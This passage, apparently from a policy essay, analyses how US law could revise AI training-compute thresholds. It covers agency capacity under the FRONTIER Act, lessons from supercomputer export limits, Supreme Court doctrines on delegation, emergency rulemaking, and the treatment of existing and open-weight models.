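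The FRONTIER Act offers little protection against favoritism. In the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary who would revise the thresholds and so decide which companies the law covers, whereas the president normally nominates the department's under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. But the Under Secretary could only exempt companies, and would have to take comments first. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow".

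The bill's bigger weakness is how little capacity it gives the Under Secretary's office. It creates the office in a single line of its definitions, with no budget, no special power to hire experts and little power to charge fees. An earlier draft gave similar work to an existing center in the department, authorized $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 and allowed higher pay for technical specialists. The new office would have 180 days to hire staff and finish three sets of regulations, half the time of the quick case above. It would also license auditors and receive incident reports. The office would probably give its lowest priority to the review of the thresholds every two years, which carries no penalty for being done badly.

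New York's amending bill has a better funding plan. The department would divide the office's costs among the large frontier developers, so the office wouldn't depend on a yearly budget vote. Companies might use their payments to demand a friendlier regulator, but their leverage would be limited because they would have to pay.

Even a well-established regulator like the EU can be short of staff. When its powers to demand access to frontier models began on August 2, 2026, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The EU can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts who advise on how to classify and evaluate models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. The panel is close to LawAI's idea of expert consultation, but advisers don't write regulations or defend them in court.

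Advisers also need figures they can trust. In November 2026, three nonprofits, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check what developers declare about compute and test results. In their letter, summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they objected that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The Commission's choice between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 makes no difference to a company that misstates its total by a factor of three.

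LawAI's list is weakest against the risk of inaction. Predictable reviews make an agency look at the threshold, and a duty to publish reasons makes silence embarrassing, but neither sets a new threshold. Where delay is the main worry, scheduled reductions that the agency may correct are safer, because the agency then has to justify stopping them.

### How discretion worked for supercomputers

American controls on computer exports gave officials this kind of discretion for more than a decade. The controls rated computers by composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The limits below applied to everyone until 1996, when the controls began sorting countries into four groups by risk. After that, the limits applied to civilian buyers in a group of about fifty countries, including China, India and Russia, who needed a license for a faster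 computer.

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Increase over the previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | |
| Early 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 times |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 times |
| Mid-1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| Early 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| Around the start of 2001 | 85,000 | 3 times |
| Early 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

Officials left the limit unchanged from January 1996 to mid-1999, then raised it less than twofold. If ordinary computers doubled in speed every 18 months, as a common rule of thumb has it, they became about five times as fast in that time. Officials then raised the limit nearly sevenfold in about 18 months. Over the five years to 2001 they raised it 12-fold, while computers became about ten times as fast by the same rule. If the 1996 limit was right when they set it, the 2001 limit was about right too, but the limit lagged behind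 computer speeds for most of the period.

Congress was partly responsible for the delay. In 1997, after reports that American computers had reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, it required exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to those fifty or so countries. Several agencies then had ten days to object. The president could raise the threshold, but only 180 days after sending Congress a report justifying the change.

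In July 1999 President Clinton announced an increase to 6,500 MTOPS, which took effect the following January. In the meantime Apple began to sell the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that exceeded 2,000 MTOPS. Apple publicized this with a television advertisement in which tanks surrounded the machine.

Congress cut the wait from 180 days to 60 in 2000. The FRONTIER Act would bring back the 180-day wait in a field that is changing faster. Ordinary computers became about 1.3 times as fast in 180 days, whereas the compute needed for a fixed AI capability falls over the same period by a factor of 1.7 at *g* = 3 and 2.4 at *g* = 6.

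The GAO, Congress's auditor, thought that officials were raising the limits on too little evidence. In 1998 it examined the decision behind the 1996 limits, for which officials had relied on a Stanford University study. The study concluded that the government could no longer control such computers because they were so widely available. The GAO found that the study lacked the evidence to support this conclusion and hadn't assessed what countries of concern could do with the computers. In 2002 the GAO again asked for a more thorough analysis, this time of the increase to 190,000.

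It can be true both that the limits lagged behind the market and that the government had a weak account of the military risk. Computer makers could easily show officials what was on sale, while evidence about foreign weapons programs was scarce and secret, so the evidence officials received favored higher limits. A regulator of AI models would have the same problem with developers' compute totals unless it ran its own tests.

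Congress told the president to address three matters in each report: how available the computers were, what military uses they had, and how those uses would affect national security. Auditors could point out inadequate answers, but the threshold increases took effect anyway.

Officials were slowest to replace the metric, although discretion should have been most useful there. In December 2000 the GAO called the control system ineffective and the MTOPS measure outdated, because it did not account for clusters, and recommended that the government convene a panel of experts. The government kept the measure until 2006 and raised the threshold twice more in that time. The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only high-precision calculations and gives more weight to vector processors, which scientific supercomputers often used. It still measures the machine an exporter ships, so it does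 little about buyers who link several machines after they arrive.

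## Legal limits on revision and the treatment of existing models

American officials could raise the limit on supercomputer exports repeatedly because they had set it by regulation. When Congress writes a number into a statute, an agency can change it only if Congress has authorized it to. Even then, a lower threshold can take months to come into force, and some of the models it covers may be on thousands of private computers by then.

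### Why an agency needs express power

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *UARG v EPA*. The Clean Air Act requires permits for factories and other sources that can emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year. Those figures worked for pollutants such as soot. But the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that the law also covered greenhouse gases, and even schools and office buildings can emit hundreds of tons of greenhouse gases a year. The EPA estimated that the number of sources needing one type of permit would rise from under 15,000 to about 6.1 million. To avoid this, it set a separate threshold of 100,000 tons for greenhouse gases.

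The Court rejected the new threshold. The majority reasoned that an agency may settle questions that a statute leaves open, but may not replace a clear number that turns out to work badly. The EPA lost even though its change would have spared millions of small businesses a burden. If an AI law set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and did not provide for revision, the agency therefore could not lower it as training methods improved or raise it as budgets grew.

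An agency can still choose not to enforce a threshold it considers too strict. That would not have saved the EPA's plan, because private citizens can sue polluters under the Clean Air Act, and penalties were then as high as $37,500 a day. Non-enforcement also doesn't help an agency that considers a threshold too lax, but another part of the decision might. The Court let the EPA require greenhouse-gas controls from sources that needed a permit anyway because of other pollutants. Under a suitably worded AI law, an agency might likewise add duties for a company's small, efficient models if the law already covers the company because of a large one.

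Under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of a vague statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of a law on "small electric motors". In 2010 the Department of Energy defined these as motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small, and a court deferred to the department.

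*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended judicial deference to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. But if Congress expressly authorizes an agency to define a term, courts must respect that delegation and check only that the agency stayed within its power and reasoned sensibly.

An early version of California's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model trained with enough compute to match the performance that 10^26 operations would have achieved in 2024. At *g* = 3, the threshold in the second test would have fallen to about 3.3 × 10^25 after a year. If a federal law used this wording without naming an agency to calculate the yearly figure, a company could challenge any figure an agency announced, and the agency's expertise would count only as far as it persuaded the judge.

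An executive order cannot supply the missing power. In June 2026 President Trump set up a voluntary program in which developers give the government early access to their most advanced models, and the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. The government can change which models qualify at any time, but developers can decline to take part.

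### How much power Congress can give away

Under the nondelegation doctrine, the Constitution limits how much lawmaking Congress can hand to an agency. The traditional test requires Congress to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test is easy to pass, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for failing it only twice, both times in 1935.

*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) left that test in place. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect enough money from telecommunications companies to support service in poor and rural areas. The challengers argued that Congress had to cap the amount in dollars, but the Court disagreed, six to three. It held that the word "sufficient" in the statute set both a floor and a ceiling, because the agency could not collect more than the program needed.

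That reading could matter for the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft, which requires the administrator to correct thresholds that are not "adequate". A court might treat "adequate" as it treated "sufficient" and find that a needlessly strict threshold also fails the test. But the draft's purpose clause mentions only protection, so thezvi's proposed wording, "adequate and necessary", would be safer.

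The newer major questions doctrine is harder to satisfy. Under it, courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency makes a decision of vast economic and political importance. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a 1977 emergency law that lets the president "regulate" imports, which President Trump had used to impose tariffs on nearly every trading partner. Six justices held that the law did not authorize tariffs, but only three of them, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough.

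Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) describes this split as sharp, and The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now looks more tenuous. Drafters of an AI law should not count on a weaker doctrine, because the three dissenters wanted an exception for foreign affairs, which would not help an agency that licenses American developers. All three had also joined earlier decisions that used the doctrine against domestic regulators.

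The wording of a revision power also affects how large a change it allows. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Court refused to let the government cancel $430 billion of student debt under a power to "waive or modify" loan rules, partly because "modify" suggests a modest change. By contrast, in 1976 the Court let a president impose license fees on oil under a power to "adjust" imports, although that law also required an investigation beforehand.

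On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court kept Federal Reserve governors' protection from at-will removal because of the Fed's distinct history. An AI commission would have no such history, so Congress probably could not stop a president from firing members who set a threshold he disliked.

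### Three sample clauses

Suppose three bills start with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. One lets an agency "adjust the threshold". Another requires the agency to set it "to cover models posing major security risks". The third contains a formula, such as dividing the threshold by 4.24 every year, and gives the agency no choice.

| Ruling | "May adjust the threshold" | "Shall set it to cover models posing major security risks" | Formula in the statute |
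|---|---|---|---|
| *UARG* | The agency can change the number | The agency can replace the number | The agency must apply the formula, even if it gives a bad result |
| *Loper Bright* | Judges decide how big an adjustment can be | Judges decide what "major security risks" means; the agency chooses the number | Judges settle disputes over terms such as "training compute" |
| *Consumers' Research* | Judges must look for a purpose elsewhere in the law | The purpose is clear, but the law should also exclude safe models | Very little power changes hands |
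| *Learning Resources* | A deep cut that brings in thousands of developers is at risk | Safer, because Congress stated the goal | Safest, because Congress made the choice |
| *Slaughter* | The president can decide through the agency's head | The president can replace the head but not cancel the duty | The president can influence only whoever supplies the inputs |

If an agency used its power to "adjust" the threshold to lower it from 10^26 to 10^25, a developer would argue that a 90% reduction is not an adjustment. The agency would answer that a tenfold change equals about two years of efficiency gains at *g* = 3, so the new threshold covers the same ability as the old one. This is a good argument, but the agency would have to persuade a court to accept it. Congress could avoid the dispute by writing "raise or lower, by up to a factor of ten in any year".

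A limit like that would also reassure legislators, who fear, according to the Institute for Law & AI, that an update could multiply the number of regulated models by several orders of magnitude. The EPA's reading of "pollutant" would have increased the number of permits on a similar scale.

An order that an agency "shall" set a threshold is stronger than a permission, because courts can compel the agency to comply. But someone has to sue, and a plaintiff must show a concrete injury. A developer burdened by many duties can do so easily, while a group worried about a future catastrophe may not be able to. The duty therefore needs a default, such as a scheduled reduction that applies if the agency misses its deadline.

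If the law set the threshold with a formula that used a private research group's efficiency estimate, developers would object that Congress had given government power to a private body. In *Consumers' Research*, the Court accepted a private company's role in calculating the telecommunications charges because the commission kept final authority. An AI agency should likewise have to approve the estimate before it takes effect.

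The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress can still require a quorum or a supermajority vote after *Slaughter*. On a five-member commission that needs four votes to act, two members could block a president's allies from raising a threshold, but they could also block a justified cut. A supermajority rule therefore works best when the threshold is already scheduled to fall, because the scheduled cuts would continue during a deadlock.

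The 2024 draft contains an unusual clause, quoted by Thezvi, that asks judges to amend any unconstitutional part of the act in whatever way most reduces security risks, instead of striking it. Judges often read a provision narrowly to save it, but they seldom write a replacement. If a court struck down the power to revise thresholds, the most likely result is that the starting thresholds would stay in force and nobody could change them.

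### How fast an emergency cut can take effect

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and testers find that models trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP can help a novice make a biological weapon. Lowering the threshold through an ordinary rule would take a year or more. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal rulemaking, lets an agency skip public comments and the waiting period before a rule takes effect if it has "good cause", meaning that these steps would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest.

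Courts read this exception narrowly. In 2012 a federal appeals court threw out an EPA rule, issued without public comment, that let a truck-engine maker pay a penalty and keep selling engines that broke pollution limits. The court found that only that company faced an emergency. But in 2022 the Supreme Court accepted the government's reasons for quickly requiring vaccination of health workers, because waiting would have delayed the requirement past the start of the winter flu season.

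A new weapons finding would probably count as good cause. As an example of faster rulemaking, *Legal Considerations* cites an October 2023 rule on chip sales to China, for which the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait. The rule is a weaker precedent than it seems because export-control law already exempts the department from most rulemaking procedures.

The Congressional Review Act need not delay an emergency cut. The president can waive the act's 60-day wait for major rules, and a rule with a good-cause finding can take effect at once. But if Congress later disapproves the rule, the law treats it as though it had never taken effect and bars the agency from reissuing it. An agency whose emergency tenfold cut was rejected could be unable to make even the ordinary reduction it would have made the next year.

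Congress is most likely to cancel a rule under the Congressional Review Act after an election. Rules issued in the last months of one session can be reviewed in the next, so a new Congress and a new president can cancel them. Congress had used the act only once before 2017, and that year it cancelled more than a dozen rules from the end of the Obama administration.

Drug law offers a better model for emergencies. The Attorney General can ban a new drug temporarily, 30 days after publishing a notice, if necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. The ban lapses after two years unless the government extends it for a third year or makes it permanent through the normal process. The Supreme Court upheld this power in 1991.

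| Route | Time until the lower threshold applies | How long it lasts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | About one to four years | Until the agency changes it | Too slow for an emergency |
| Rule without prior comments | Weeks | Until the agency changes it | A court may find no good cause |
| Temporary order like the drug ban | 30 days | Two years, or three with an extension | Congress has to create the power |
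| Presidential emergency in the 2024 draft | At once | Up to a year without Congress | Aimed at stopping activities, not at changing thresholds |

In 30 days the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of about 1.1 at *g* = 3 and 1.2 at *g* = 6, so the wait would make little difference. The presidential route is faster, and according to thezvi it would allow the president to suspend permits, seize model weights or order a general moratorium. The draft also permits other actions consistent with the act, and a president might rely on that phrase to lower a threshold. Doing so would be risky after *Learning Resources*. Roberts found no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency laws, and he contrasted the vague tariff claim with statutes that name the power and cap it, one of them at 15% for 150 days. An emergency clause could follow that form by letting the president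 cut a threshold by up to tenfold for up to a year.

### What happens to models that already exist

When a threshold falls, it can cover existing models that were trained legally. In *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an agency cannot make retroactive rules unless Congress expressly allows it. Without that authorization, an agency could not fine a company for having trained a model without a permit before one was required. It could still regulate what the company does with the model after the change, such as selling access to it.

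Full grandfathering permanently exempts every existing model. The 2024 draft has a grandfather clause for existing systems, according to thezvi. Drafters of such a clause should specify whether "existing" means existing when the act passes or when a threshold later changes. If it means the latter, every reduction in the threshold would exempt all models already trained.

Exemptions for existing products can last for decades. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the EPA before making a new chemical but let about 62,000 chemicals already in use stay on the market. Over the next four decades, the EPA ordered testing for about 200 of them and restricted five.

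AI models go out of date much faster than chemicals, so the exemption would do less harm. An older model is also less dangerous than a new one trained with the same compute, because its developer used older methods. A model trained *a* years ago with *C* operations is about as capable as a new one trained with *C* / *g*^*a*. At *g* = 3, a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations two years ago matches a new one at 3.3 × 10^24, well below a lowered threshold of 10^25. One that took the same compute six months ago matches a new one at 1.7 × 10^25, so the law should cover it. Exempting models by age with this formula would be more accurate than exempting them all, but it would still miss an old model that someone improves with newer fine-tuning methods.

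Other laws attach duties to new deployment. Under New York's law, a developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a summary for the insurance industry. Under the FRONTIER Act, publishing a model's weights can count as a substantial modification if it calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This trigger is sensible because publication cannot be reversed. The drawback of tying duties to new deployment is that a dangerous model can stay in service unchanged without any new duty.

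A compliance period brings existing models under the law after a delay. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act gave developers two years to comply for general-purpose models they had put on the market before August 2025. Since companies often retire models within two years, this came close to an exemption. The FRONTIER Act would give a large developer until one year after enactment or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later, to publish its safety framework. If the Under Secretary raised a threshold, the change would take effect after 180 days and apply only to later obligations, so it would not excuse a company's earlier violations.

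### One threshold cut, two models

Suppose a threshold falls from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, and the law gives developers of existing models 90 days to comply. Two companies each trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP six months earlier. Model A runs only on its developer's servers. The developer of model B published its weights, and 50,000 people have downloaded them.

| Duty | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
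| Register the training plan in advance | Too late | Too late |
| Test for dangerous abilities | Possible | Possible, for anyone with a copy |
| Publish a safety report | Possible | Possible |
| Protect the weights from theft | Possible | Pointless |
| Block dangerous requests | Possible | Possible only for companies that host the model; other users can remove its safeguards |
| Report incidents | Possible | Only those that others bring to light |
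| Withdraw the model | Possible within hours | The developer can take down its own copy, but the others remain |

Model A's developer bears nearly all of the cost. It can pass this cost on to customers or retire the model. Retiring the model would mean giving up what the developer still hoped to earn from a training run that used about $21 million of computing at 2024 prices, and customers who built products on the model would have to switch to another.

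Model B's developer pays less because it cannot carry out most of the duties, and the public bears the remaining risk. A rule that fined developers for every unmet duty would penalize this company for a legal release without making anyone safer. A better rule would require the developer to test the model and publish the results, and require cloud companies that offer the model to block dangerous requests. Those companies can still block requests, although they would be paying for the developer's decision to release the model.

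Putting duties on everyone who holds a copy would be much worse. Under the 2024 draft, possessing the weights of a high-concern system requires a separate permit, and using a frontier model without a permit is a misdemeanor punishable by up to a year in jail. Without the grandfather clause, a threshold that moved model B into that tier would require its 50,000 users to apply for permits. A panel of three judges would have 60 days to decide each application. The EPA had feared a similar increase, from about 800 applications a year for one permit to nearly 82,000, and expected delays of a decade.

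Liability could move some of the cost back to model B's developer. The 2024 draft makes developers strictly liable for harm and rules out open source as a defense. Courts usually presume that a new law does not apply to past conduct, so they might not apply this rule to an earlier release. Ordinary negligence law would still apply, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts could treat a model's training compute as evidence that its developer should have foreseen the harm.

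The law has most influence over a model like B before its release, so announcing a lower threshold can set off a rush to release models. If an agency proposes lowering the threshold to 10^25, takes comments for 60 days and exempts every model released before the final rule, developers with models between 10^25 and 10^26 have a reason to publish their weights quickly. The agency can remove that reason by exempting only models released before the date of the proposal. It could also argue that the risk of a rush is good cause to skip advance comments. Courts accepted that argument for price controls in the 1970s, because advance notice would have led sellers to raise their prices before the controls began.
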